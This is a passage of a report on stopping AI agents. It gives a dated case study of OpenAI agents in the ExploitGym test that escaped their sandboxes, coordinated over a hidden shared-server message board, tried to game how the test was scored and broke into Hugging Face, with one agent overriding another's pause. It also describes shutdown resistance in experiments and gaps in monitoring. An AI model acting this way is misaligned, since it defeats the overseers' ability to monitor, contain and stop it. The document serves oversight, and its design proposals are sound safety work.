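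Only 12% of respondents told ISACA that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. According to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*, 39% did not know whether a documented process existed. These respondents work in security and governance, so if they don't know, frontline staff such as clerks and nurses probably don't either.

Some companies that sell AI security tools publish polls in which a third or more of organisations say they couldn't shut down a rogue agent. These polls deserve less weight than ISACA's because the companies profit from alarming answers. Respondents may also mean very different things by "rogue agent", from a chatbot that insults customers to a program that copies itself to other servers.

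OpenAI adopted a more specific rule after the breakout in July 2026. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor reads the reasoning that agents write down as they work and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. As on Toyota's assembly line, they stop the work when in doubt, without having to prove that the danger is real. But an agent can do a lot in half an hour, and the rule protects people only if the monitor notices the problem. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves fewer cues for anyone monitoring them.

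### The stops that these records don't count

If the accounts clerk paused the invoice agent, none of these sources would count it. Anthropic's interruption figures cover only people who set the agent's task themselves. The incident database would include her only if the fault became public, and the product catalogue records whether a control exists, not who uses it. ISACA asked specialists about their organisation's procedures but did not ask frontline staff whether they had ever stopped anything.

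None of these records shows how often employees stop an agent that belongs to someone else. The 9% of turns that programmers interrupt cannot stand in for that rate, because the programmers had almost nothing to lose. Nor can the 41% of available stops used in Perez's incidents, because many of those stops belonged to companies, agencies and courts. An employer could calculate the rate from its own logs, but only if they recorded who paused each run as well as who started it. Many systems may record a pause under a shared administrator account, so the log would not identify the employee who first noticed the fault.

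## Case reports of AI agents that were stopped late

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop a group of AI agents before it broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI later published a dated account, so we can compare what people knew at each point with what they did. The agents were in internal testing, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do. The case is useful for studying how people react when they discover that agents are misbehaving, but these test conditions make it a poor guide to how often ordinary office agents misbehave.

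### What the agents were supposed to do

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, a research model that the company never intended to release was responsible for most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part.

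Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and they found a way to leave each other messages on a shared server that supplied them with software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, used the server this way in July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those 700 were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so that they could get credit for tasks they had not properly solved.

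### Five chances to stop

The first chance came in late May, during earlier training runs. An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI doesn't say which team, whom it told or whether it considered stopping anything. Some employees therefore knew in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident apparently did not, although The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company "knew in late May".

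On 27 June, a security tool flagged scanning of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the shared server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run "was not required". This is the clearest missed chance to stop the run in the case, because people had noticed the behaviour, investigated it and made a decision. The break-in at Hugging Face happened two weeks later.

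The agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before that alert, but the responders seem not to have discovered this until 5 July. By then, the agents' heavy use had knocked the server out. This time the staff acted. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the weakness they had found and built a replacement. They resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

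According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the server happened to clear the agents' message board, and the leaders responsible for the response did not know that the board existed or grasp what it meant. They fixed the fault they knew about and restarted agents that still behaved the same way. On 8 July, agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. The decision to restart probably mattered as much as the earlier decision not to stop, since a longer pause might have given someone time to connect the server's failure with what other staff had seen in May and June.

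The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Nobody at OpenAI faced a decision about stopping them, because nobody there knew about the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company took about a week to find out and that its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. The attack faded after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many ended at once, but it was probably not a response to the attack, since OpenAI was not yet aware of it.

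Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

OpenAI's last chance to stop the agents came on 19 July, when its security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for that security tool. At 16:50, nearly five hours after the alert, they were still taking control of parts of the test environment. OpenAI says it stopped the active evaluations shortly after investigating, but gives no exact time. It linked the attack on Hugging Face to its agents on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

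Stopping everything took longer still. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models. On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and use of the model that had led the attack. It then discovered that another version from the same family was still running, and shut that down on 29 July.

Early reporting made the delay look shorter. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* counted at least a week between the first signs of trouble and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible, based on a Reuters timeline that starts on 9 July. The delay was nearly eight weeks when counted from what the internal team saw in late May.

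### Agents that told each other to stop

METR found that the agents developed conventions such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to coordinate what they were doing. These didn't always halt work. In OpenAI's account, a group of agents waited when one asked them to hold, but another agent complained that its requests to pause had been ignored.

In one case, an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Pausing over a doubtful action gives people a chance to step in only if the pause alerts someone and other agents can't lift it. In this case, no person was watching, and any agent with access to the message board could try to restart the work.

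### Why the on-call staff left the run going

OpenAI has published the decision of 27 June but not the reasons for it. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company's report contains essentially no reasoning by its employees. The METR investigation can't supply the reasons either, because its three researchers, one of them from the nonprofit Redwood Research, studied how the agents behaved, and OpenAI's response was outside their remit. Any explanation of why the staff let the run continue is therefore an inference.

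The responders most likely misjudged the risk. OpenAI says that the wider implications of the message board and the internet access were not yet understood in early July. The test also made the danger easy to underestimate. The agents' task in ExploitGym is to hack, so a responder who traced a hacking alert to ExploitGym could reasonably have thought the test explained the alert. But it mattered more whether the agents were attacking the practice targets or OpenAI's own server, and the responders had evidence that it was the server.

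Pausing the run could have been worthwhile even if a serious attack seemed unlikely. If a pause would have prevented the incident and done a hundredth as much harm, OpenAI should have paused once the chance of such an incident passed about 1%. The real ratio is unknown, but the incident led OpenAI to rebuild a compromised cluster, quarantine a model and delay some of its main training runs, so a few days without test results would have been a small loss by comparison.

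Some outside experts judge the staff more harshly. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams says the security team clearly knew that agents were exploiting the server, and calls its failure to add monitoring "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI's list of its fixes of 5 and 6 July doesn't mention any new monitoring, which supports him. But like everyone outside the company, he is judging from the published report. IANS also quotes OpenAI as admitting that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but the technical report uses the much weaker "could have".

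### Who was supposed to decide

Unclear ownership is a better explanation for what happened in early July. One OpenAI team had seen the message board and the internet access in May, and responders had come across a message board again in June, but the leaders in charge in July didn't know about it. It is documented that the information didn't reach them, but it is an inference that nobody had the job of passing it on. OpenAI's plans support that inference, since the company now intends to specify which teams must take part in such a response and who may make the main decisions.

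Giving more people the right to stop the agents would not necessarily have solved this. The team that saw the internet access in May might already have had that right, or might have thought security was responsible for the matter. It evidently lacked an effective way to report what it had seen to the people who later decided whether to restart.

### Missing tools and the pressure to release

Missing tools explain why nobody stopped the agents during the days of the attack. OpenAI monitored these tests less closely than it normally monitors its customer products, so nobody saw the agents reach Hugging Face. But a lack of tools can't easily explain what happened on 27 June, when the alert reached the right people and the on-call staff advised that a stop was unnecessary.

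The documentary evidence of production pressure concerns an earlier decision. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article republished by Business Standard, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident to say that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The Times saw these messages, but the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the employees, whom the newspaper did not name.

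OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to a Chinese summary of the article (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). His statement is consistent with the emails, since a company can have such channels and still reject the concerns raised through them.

The emails don't show that the on-call staff were thinking about a release date on 27 June. The model behind most of the attack was never going to be released, although the same evaluations covered a commercial one. Schedule pressure may have caused harm earlier. If executives turned down better monitoring because it would slow the tests, then the schedule was part of the reason nobody could see the attack between 11 and 13 July, and so even a brave and careful employee could not have stopped it then.

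Nothing published so far shows that fear kept anyone from stopping the run. Two employees challenged top executives in writing and nothing changed, which looks more like futility than fear. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, too late to have influenced anyone in June. But employees who stay silent out of fear don't usually write that down, so we can't rule fear out.

Of the four causes of a missed stop in the accident cases, failure to recognise the problem therefore fits this case best. That failure took three forms, which need different remedies. The June responders saw the behaviour but misread it, the July leaders lacked information that colleagues had, and nobody was receiving warnings during the attack.

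### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is part of a longer procedure, which the company described on 26 August 2026. Its monitors check the agents' actions as well as their reasoning. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity surfacing, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. People who are paged may end the experiment at once. OpenAI expects the paged teams to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

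"Expected to pause" is weaker than an order, but the new rule could have mattered on 27 June because it shifts the burden of argument from those who want to stop a run to those who want to continue it. Like the gas industry's written procedures, the rule also gives a responder something to cite if the stop proves needless.

Even if everyone meets both targets, the agents could keep working for an hour after the first sign of trouble. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, an average of over 500 an hour. OpenAI is also building a system that would automatically stop an evaluation if the people it pages don't respond within a short time. That wouldn't help if someone responded but mistakenly decided that nothing was wrong.

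The 30-minute rule depends heavily on what counts as a false alert. The alert of 27 June was true, because agents were scanning the network. If the responders had classed it as false because hacking is normal in a hacking test, the rule would have allowed the run to continue. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised communication between agents. The responders did recognise a message board, and with such a list they would not also have had to judge how dangerous it was.

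OpenAI has also promised to define who may pause or terminate an activity, isolate a system and approve its return to service. Defining who may approve a restart is unusual, since none of the laws and standards in Perez's survey does so. The table lists the new measures, some still under development in August, alongside the five chances to stop. The entries in the right-hand column are inferences.

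| Chance to stop | Most relevant new measure | How people could still miss the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A procedure for escalating misbehaviour that employees notice | The team doesn't think what it saw is serious enough to report |
| 27 June | A pause unless staff can show the alert is false | Staff dismiss real hacking as part of the test |
| 5 to 7 July | Defined authority to approve a restart | The person who approves it hasn't heard about earlier warnings |
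| 11 to 13 July | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning and actions | The monitor misses a new kind of behaviour |
| 19 July | A tool that halts every run of a given type | Staff don't know that a related model is running elsewhere |

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made this judgement after studying the attack in detail, and a monitor will usually do better on an incident its designers already understand. Someone would also still have had to act on the page to stop the agents. The on-call staff had a warning two weeks before the breach, far more time than the new monitor would have given them.

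### A pause that the company had promised in advance

In August, OpenAI paused some of its AI training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development because of safety concerns. OpenAI said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. It had also found that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its written policy, which committed it to pausing development at that level. OpenAI says Astra took no part in the attack.

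The written threshold probably made the pause easier, because executives did not have to decide during a crisis whether the risk was bad enough. The incident may also have helped, since the whole industry was watching by then. This was a decision about the company's development programme, which is very different from an engineer halting one run at a weekend. Still, it suggests that OpenAI could stop expensive work when it had agreed beforehand on what would require it. For companies that only use agents, IANS's experts similarly recommend clear thresholds for when an agent's unexpected behaviour becomes an incident, preselected actions for isolating it, and an investigation before anyone restores its access.

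### How far this applies to agents at work

Agents that serve customers should be much less likely to behave this way. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, giving models the instructions and software that customers get could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI examined. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, but a large improvement is believable because the evaluation deliberately left safeguards out.

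A low failure rate can still produce incidents when a company uses agents constantly. If one run in 100 went wrong in testing and safeguards cut that to one in 10,000, a business with 1,000 runs a day would still have a bad one about every ten days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, hacked real systems during tests before release.

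People could easily respond the same way in an accounts department. Suppose a clerk tells the IT team that the invoice agent has paid a supplier twice. The team finds that the agent resends a payment whenever the bank is slow to confirm it, decides that this is normal, and leaves the agent on. A week later the payment system crashes, and another team fixes it and restarts the agent without hearing from the clerk. The agent is still paying invoices twice, even though everyone involved investigated carefully and nobody was afraid to act.

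## Designing a stop right that frontline staff will use

If the accounts clerk had a pause button, she could hold the payments while the IT teams worked out what was wrong. She would also need someone to come when she presses it, another way to pay suppliers, and a rule that nobody restarts the agent without hearing why she stopped it. An employer can adapt most of this from practices that factories, refineries and unions already use. For some of these practices, the only evidence is a written rule, which shows that people agreed to it but not that it worked.

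### A pause that everyone can press

The first part is a pause control for everyone who works with the agent or its results. Pressing it stops the agent from starting new work and calls a colleague to check, who can lift the pause in seconds if nothing is wrong. The agent keeps its accounts and data, and other agents keep running.

The control should sit where staff already see the agent's work, such as at the top of the daily payment report, because an agent that runs on a timer may never show them a cancel button. The program that carries out the agent's requests should enforce the pause, and the agent should have no way to lift it. Telling the model to accept a pause is a poor substitute. In the shutdown experiments that Perez summarises, most models resisted more often when researchers moved the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, the standing instructions that take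 priority over what a user types.

The right to stop an agent has to extend to contractors and temporary staff. In 2007, a contractor's crew was recoating the inside of a water tunnel at an Xcel Energy hydroelectric plant in Colorado when solvent caught fire, and five of the 11 workers died. The United Steelworkers guide quotes the US Chemical Safety Board's finding that the contract let Xcel's employees order the crew to stop unsafe work but did not give the crew that authority. The crew was closest to the danger, though it might not have recognised it in time. A company that pays an outside firm to check its agent's refunds would repeat the mistake if only its own employees could stop the agent.

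The evidence for giving many people an easy way to pause an agent is fairly good but indirect. It comes from bystanders in street-camera footage and experiments, and from programmers who interrupt their own agents, not from staff who halt an agent their employer runs.

Abrupt stops can do harm. According to Perez, an escalator's emergency button halts it at once and can injure people, while a "glide stop", used when there is no emergency, slows it gradually so that riders don't fall. The frontline pause should work like a glide stop. An agent that issues refunds, for example, would finish or cleanly cancel the refund it had begun and take no new ones. If each refund takes 20 seconds and a fault is costing $500 a minute, finishing the last one adds at most about $167 to the loss, which is usually better than leaving a record of a refund that the bank never sent.

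A pause also has to suspend work the agent has already passed on, such as scheduled tasks and instructions to other systems. The agent's owner should list these before deployment and test that the pause suspends them. Some agents can't be paused safely. If an agent controls the ventilation in an operating theatre, staff need a control that switches the ventilation to manual operation, and a hospital that can't provide one has a good reason not to use the agent.

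### What a fast pause is worth

Suppose a shop's refund agent develops a fault that costs $500 a minute, and a customer service worker notices it. Without a pause control, she tells her manager, who looks for an administrator, and the shop loses $20,000 before the agent stops 40 minutes later. With a pause control, she stops it within 3 minutes and the shop loses $1,500, which is $18,500 less.

Suppose also that each minute a pause delays refunds costs $20, and that a colleague needs 10 minutes to confirm that nothing is wrong. A false pause then costs $200. Catching a fault saves $18,500, so the stop right pays for itself up to about 92 false pauses per fault caught (18,500 / 200 = 92.5). The shop's stopping threshold is therefore about a 1% chance of a fault.

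These numbers are invented, and changing one of them can change the answer a great deal.

| Version of the example | Saved by a justified pause | Cost of a false pause | False pauses that one justified pause pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $18,500 | $200 | 92 |
| The colleague takes two hours to check | $18,500 | $2,400 | 7 |
| Escalation takes only 10 minutes | $3,500 | $200 | 17 |
| An automatic limit halts the agent after 4 minutes | $500 | $200 | 2 |

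The last row shows that when software can detect a fault, an automatic limit may prevent most of the harm. The pause is more useful for faults that a limit would miss, such as refunds of a normal size that go to the wrong customers.

The calculation leaves out fixed costs. If keeping a colleague available costs $60,000 a year and 100 false pauses add $20,000, staff have to catch five faults a year to cover the cost of the stop right. If the agent has ten such faults a year, that means catching at least half. The shop would lose money if staff caught only a third.

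### Who may order a larger shutdown

Disabling an account or server that many programs share disrupts much more than pausing one agent, so fewer people should be able to do it. California's 2017 refinery rule, as published by the California Department of Industrial Relations, is a useful precedent because it divides authority by the size of the stop. Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious physical harm. That employee may only recommend shutting down a unit, but the qualified operator in charge can order it.

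The United Steelworkers guide interprets the rule as letting the operator act without management's approval, but the rule's text grants the authority without mentioning approval. An employer that copies the rule should add that the shutdown needs no one's approval, so that operators don't have to work out in an emergency whether it does.

A right to recommend is weak if the person who receives the recommendation can ignore it. The California rule addresses this partly by requiring refineries to document every recommendation to shut down a process and every shutdown. Refineries must also answer written hazard reports, which workers may submit anonymously, within 30 days. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2016), a statement of reasons for the rule, explains that employees are often the first to notice hazards and that the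 records help evaluate whether stop-work procedures are effective. The regulator can demand these records, so it could check how often operators across the state's refineries shut down a process when colleagues recommend it.

The wording of the stop-work provisions has not changed so far. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025) proposes amendments to the rule that would not change them, but would add that employers need not accept the recommendations or findings of employee representatives. CalMatters' *After refinery explosions, California lawmakers move to preserve safety rules* (2026) reports that lawmakers were advancing SB 966, a union-backed bill opposed by industry, to put the existing worker protections into state law. A fact sheet on the California State Senate website lists stop-work procedures among those protections.

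For an AI agent, the division of authority could look like this:

| What stops | Who may stop it | Who may restart it |
|---|---|---|
| New work by one agent | Anyone who works with the agent or its results | The colleague who checks it, if there is no fault |
| Every run of that agent, and its access to payments | The colleague who checks it, or the shift lead | A person with restart authority |
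| An account or server that other programs share | The on-call administrator | A person with restart authority, after consulting the other programs' owners |

Frontline staff would have more power over an agent than the California rule gives most refinery workers over a unit. This is reasonable because pausing an office agent for ten minutes is usually far cheaper and safer than shutting down a refinery unit. Anyone should also be able to recommend the two larger stops, and whoever receives the recommendation should have to record an answer within minutes. Regulators can put such a division of authority into law, as the California rule does, but the rule is not evidence that refinery workers speak up more than they used to.

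A company could instead let any one employee stop everything. The "one-vote veto" reported at Luyan Industries sounds like such a right, but the report is an unverified anecdote. Even if it is accurate, another employer can't learn from the phrase alone what one vote could stop, how often anyone used it or how the company treated them afterwards. False stops are also a concern. By the earlier arithmetic, with fifty fairly careful people holding this right, they could shut down a company's entire payment system in about 39% of shifts.

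### Someone who comes, and a way to keep working

The pause should call a named responder, who starts looking at the problem within a few minutes, in person or on a screen. As with the andon cord in car plants, the worker is asking for help and doesn't have to prove that anything is wrong. Decades of use there make this one of the better-supported parts of the design, although the evidence comes from observation, not trials. The responder needs a deputy to cover when she is away.

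The responder decides whether to lift the pause, keep it or order a larger stop, and can do so before finding the cause. Knight Capital's technology team spent most of the 45-minute incident looking for the cause while the loss-making trades continued.

An office probably needs fewer responders per worker than Toyota, where a visitor counted one team leader for every eight workers. If 50 people each make a false pause in one shift out of 100, the responder gets one false call every two shifts on average. At 10 minutes a call, that averages five minutes of work per shift. A shift lead could handle these calls alongside her usual job if she can leave that job immediately.

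If she checks and still doesn't know, the agent should stay paused, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires when staff can't show that an alarm is false. Chemical plants often build a similar default into their equipment, and Perez describes a common arrangement in which a loss of power or signal moves the process towards a safe state. The practice is well established in plants, but OpenAI's rule is too new for anyone to know how well the default works for AI agents.

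The refund example shows that the default has a limit. An extra minute of pause costs $20 and a minute of the fault costs $500, so once checks stop turning up anything new, the pause is worth keeping only if the chance of a fault is above 4% (20 / 500). A responder who puts that chance at 1% should lift the pause, but one who puts it at 10% should leave the agent off, even though it is probably working properly.

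Losing a safeguard should also trigger a pause. The US Chemical Safety Board argues that losing a critical barrier warrants a stop even if the danger is not imminent. If the refund agent's log or spending limit fails, staff can no longer rely on that safeguard to reveal or contain a mistake, so the agent should pause even if every refund so far looks right.

While the agent is off, somebody may have to do its work. In one of Perez's scenarios, a misaligned agent diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover, and the population has no other supply.

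Few office agents are that important. Say the refund agent handles 120 refunds an hour and a person can handle 12. The shop would need ten people to replace it, and no employer will keep ten people on standby in case it fails. But a ten-minute pause delays only 20 refunds, and most customers can wait. Staff need a way to issue the few urgent ones by hand. For longer stops, the shop should decide beforehand which refunds staff will process and which it will delay.

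The manual work should not automatically fall on the person who pressed the button, or every stop will take up her afternoon, whether she was right or wrong. The best support for a manual fallback is the study of water repair crews, who readily handed over jobs when someone else could finish them. The study can't show how much difference a fallback would make elsewhere.

### No penalty for an honest mistake

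The model contract in the United Steelworkers guide forbids any discipline or loss of pay, seniority or benefits for using stop-work authority, even if there turns out to have been no hazard. The protection covers everyone affected by the stop, as well as the person who called it. This is sensible, because colleagues who lost wages because of the stop would have good reason to resent whoever called it.

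Some union contracts give workers less protection. The agreement with the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs bars discipline for anyone who refuses unsafe work in good faith, but it guarantees compensation for lost pay only if the hazard proves real, so a worker who is honestly mistaken may lose money.

An employer can also penalise people without meaning to. If a clerk earns a bonus for the number of refunds her team completes, every pause reduces her pay unless the employer leaves the paused time out of the calculation. A manager whose bonus depends on keeping the agent running has a similar reason to discourage pauses. California's refinery rule requires employers to assess, at least every five years, how well they prevent incentive schemes from discouraging hazard reports. Companies that use agents could do the same for pauses.

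Removing penalties is easy to justify but may achieve little by itself, because fear of blame clearly affected a decision in only one of the five accidents examined earlier.

A rule that protects honest mistakes will also protect some people who pause an agent for other reasons, such as wanting a break or fearing that the agent will replace them. London's railway byelaws fine passengers who activate an emergency system without reasonable cause. An employer that tried something similar would probably punish more honest staff than dishonest ones. Suppose staff make 100 false pauses, of which 95 are honest. A manager who recognises 80% of the dishonest ones, but misjudges 10% of the honest ones, would punish four dishonest people and nine or ten honest ones, and their colleagues would conclude that they too could be punished for an honest mistake.

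Punishment should therefore require clear evidence that the person knew nothing was wrong, such as a message admitting it. Someone other than the agent's owner should judge the evidence, as at Cleveland-Cliffs, where an arbitrator decides whether the worker acted in good faith. Misuse is easier to trace in software than on an escalator, where anyone can press the button and walk away, because a login records who paused the agent and how often. In the refund example, five dishonest pauses cost only $1,000, and an employee who dislikes the agent may be the first to notice a real fault. If a whole department keeps pausing an agent to protect its jobs, the employer has a labour dispute and should negotiate with the staff.

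A law could make the employer's promise enforceable, and California nearly passed one for hospitals and clinics. The June 2026 version of *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (California Legislature, 2026) would have banned retaliation against workers providing direct patient care solely because they overrode, or relied on, the output of software that informs clinical decisions. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom approved seven of the nine AI bills that unions wanted but vetoed two that would have protected health care workers.

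Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) lists AB 2575 among the bills the governor vetoed on 30 September. He objected that California's Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond the office's expertise. He signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when such software informs care. A company policy can largely avoid the problem he raised with AB 2575 by protecting every honest pause, because nobody then has to decide whether the nurse was medically right.

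### Keeping the right from becoming a duty

Once staff have a pause button, the company can ask after every bad payment why nobody pressed it. Perez discusses the "liability sponge", Elish and Hwang's term for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system without controlling it. The accounts clerk could easily become one, especially if she has 400 payments and no time to review them.

Careful wording can reduce the danger. In its guide, the United Steelworkers union objects to policies that give workers the "authority, responsibility, and obligation" to stop, because the last two words turn a right into a duty. The US Chemical Safety Board made a similar criticism of the federal offshore rule. Under British offshore regulations, a safety representative's powers impose no duty on the representative. Norwegian law protects representatives from liability for losses caused by halting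 work. An employer could write both protections into its policy on agents, so that staff may pause an agent but don't have to, and are not liable for losses caused by the pause.

The vetoed California bill would also have barred companies that developed or deployed the software from arguing in court that a health worker's failure to override it relieved them of legal responsibility for the harm. They could still have presented evidence about how much other people were at fault. National Nurses United, a union that supported the bill, said it would keep them from easily evading accountability. According to Nonalgorithmic, the governor's veto message does not discuss this part of the bill.

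Better wording won't help much if a company relies on its staff to catch faults that it could have prevented. The United Steelworkers guide treats stop-work authority as a fallback for when better protections fail, and it asks whether an employer is using the right to compensate for poor maintenance or too few staff. The refund agent should have an automatic limit whether or not people can pause it. If the agent issues $500 of unusual refunds a minute, a $2,000 limit halts it in four minutes, even when everyone is at lunch.

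### Restarting the agent and reporting back

The responder can lift a pause if a check finds nothing wrong. If she confirms a fault, someone else should decide when the agent restarts, preferably someone whose deadlines don't depend on the agent. That person should have to ask the employee who stopped the agent, and anyone who reported earlier trouble, what they saw. OpenAI's restart in July 2026 is the best evidence for this requirement, since the leaders in charge did not know what colleagues had noticed in May and June. But it is a single case, and the leaders might have made the same decision even if they had heard about the earlier warnings.

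Union contracts can require agreement as well as consultation. At Chevron Phillips Chemical, stopped work may not resume until the people affected have discussed the safety issues and reached a consensus. The union's model procedure also requires management to tell every affected shift what changed, and allows only qualified people with restart authority to restart the work.

If restarting requires consensus, one unconvinced worker can keep the work from resuming, so the union's model procedure provides for immediate arbitration. This makes sense where a mistaken restart could kill someone. With the refund agent, however, each day spent waiting for an arbitrator would cost $28,800, more than the original fault would have cost without a pause button. For agents that can't injure anyone, it is probably enough to have the person with restart authority record a reply to the objections, and to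 let the employee who made them appeal to a second manager the same day.

An employer can also restart an agent gradually. After the US government's order of June 2026, Anthropic restored access to its two withdrawn models in stages, once it had trained a filter to block the demonstrated way around their safeguards. The refund agent could restart with a person checking every refund before it goes out. The checks should include the kind of refund that went wrong, because a short run of ordinary ones proves little. An agent that gets one refund in seven wrong still has about a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

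The employee who stopped the agent should hear the same day what the responder found and what will change. California's refineries have 30 days to answer a written hazard report, which is too long for someone who must decide that afternoon whether to stop the agent again. A quick answer matters most to people who stay silent because they expect nothing to change. Feedback may also help staff recognise faults, as it probably did for the programmers who supervised a coding agent.

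Staff who pause an agent and turn out to be wrong also need a response. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry-funded body quoted in the United Steelworkers guide, advises leaders to compliment employees who stop work and to avoid second-guessing them. In the refund example, the right can pay for itself even if 92 of 93 pauses are false, so a manager who thanks only the people who find a fault would ignore nearly everyone who used the right as intended. The guide recommends asking people before praising them publicly, since some would rather their colleagues didn't know.

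The union's model contract requires every use of the right, including threatened use, to be entered in the company's reporting system and regularly reviewed by a joint committee of managers and workers. Recording threatened stops is a good idea for agents too. If five clerks nearly paused the invoice agent last month, a log of only actual pauses would not show it.

### Measuring use with planted faults

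An employer can test whether staff will use the right by planting faults in the agent's work and counting how many they stop. Because the employer knows how many faults it planted, it can calculate the share that staff stopped, which ordinary logs don't allow. Researchers used the same method in the experiments on coding agents and permission requests, but an employer can use it with people doing their own jobs, with their own managers nearby.

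The employer should announce the programme but not the timing of each fault. It might tell staff, for example, that they can expect about two a month and that nobody will be scored individually. A secret test would look like a trap, and people who felt tricked might trust the company's promises less. The fault should resemble a real one, such as a duplicate refund with a slightly different reference number, and a separate block should keep any money from leaving. The responder should come as usual, so that the drill also measures how long she takes. The coordinator should tell her that the fault was planted before she orders a larger shutdown.

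If staff stop 14 of 20 planted faults, the usage rate is 70%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so the employer can't be sure that staff would stop even half. With 70 out of 100, it would be about 60% to 79%, but planting 100 faults at two a month would take more than four years. An improvement from 14 to 17 out of 20 could easily be chance. The intervals also assume that the results are independent, so the true uncertainty is greater if the same four clerks saw five faults each.

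The reasons for the six missed faults may be more useful than the percentage. Perhaps three clerks never opened the report, and need a clearer one or more time to read it. Perhaps one looked for the button and couldn't find it, and needs one that is easier to find. Perhaps two saw the fault but didn't want to bother anyone, and need to believe that pressing the button won't annoy people. The employer should have someone other than their manager ask the clerks what happened, soon enough that they still remember.

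The employer should also count how often staff pause the agent when there is no fault, planted or real, because a department that paused it every ten minutes would catch nearly every fault but get little work done. Staff need to treat every suspected fault as real, because one eventually will be, and someone who assumes it is a drill may leave it for the coordinator to clear up.

Drills probably overstate how often people would stop a real fault. Staff who know that the company plants faults will look harder for them, and pressing the button is less embarrassing when the fault may be a test. That second effect could be useful, since drills give people an excuse to pause the agent on a slight suspicion. An employer can check the drill result against a random audit of work that nobody stopped. If staff stop 70% of planted faults but, judging by the audit, only 13% of real ones, the planted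 faults are probably too easy to spot, or people are readier to press the button when they think it might be a drill.
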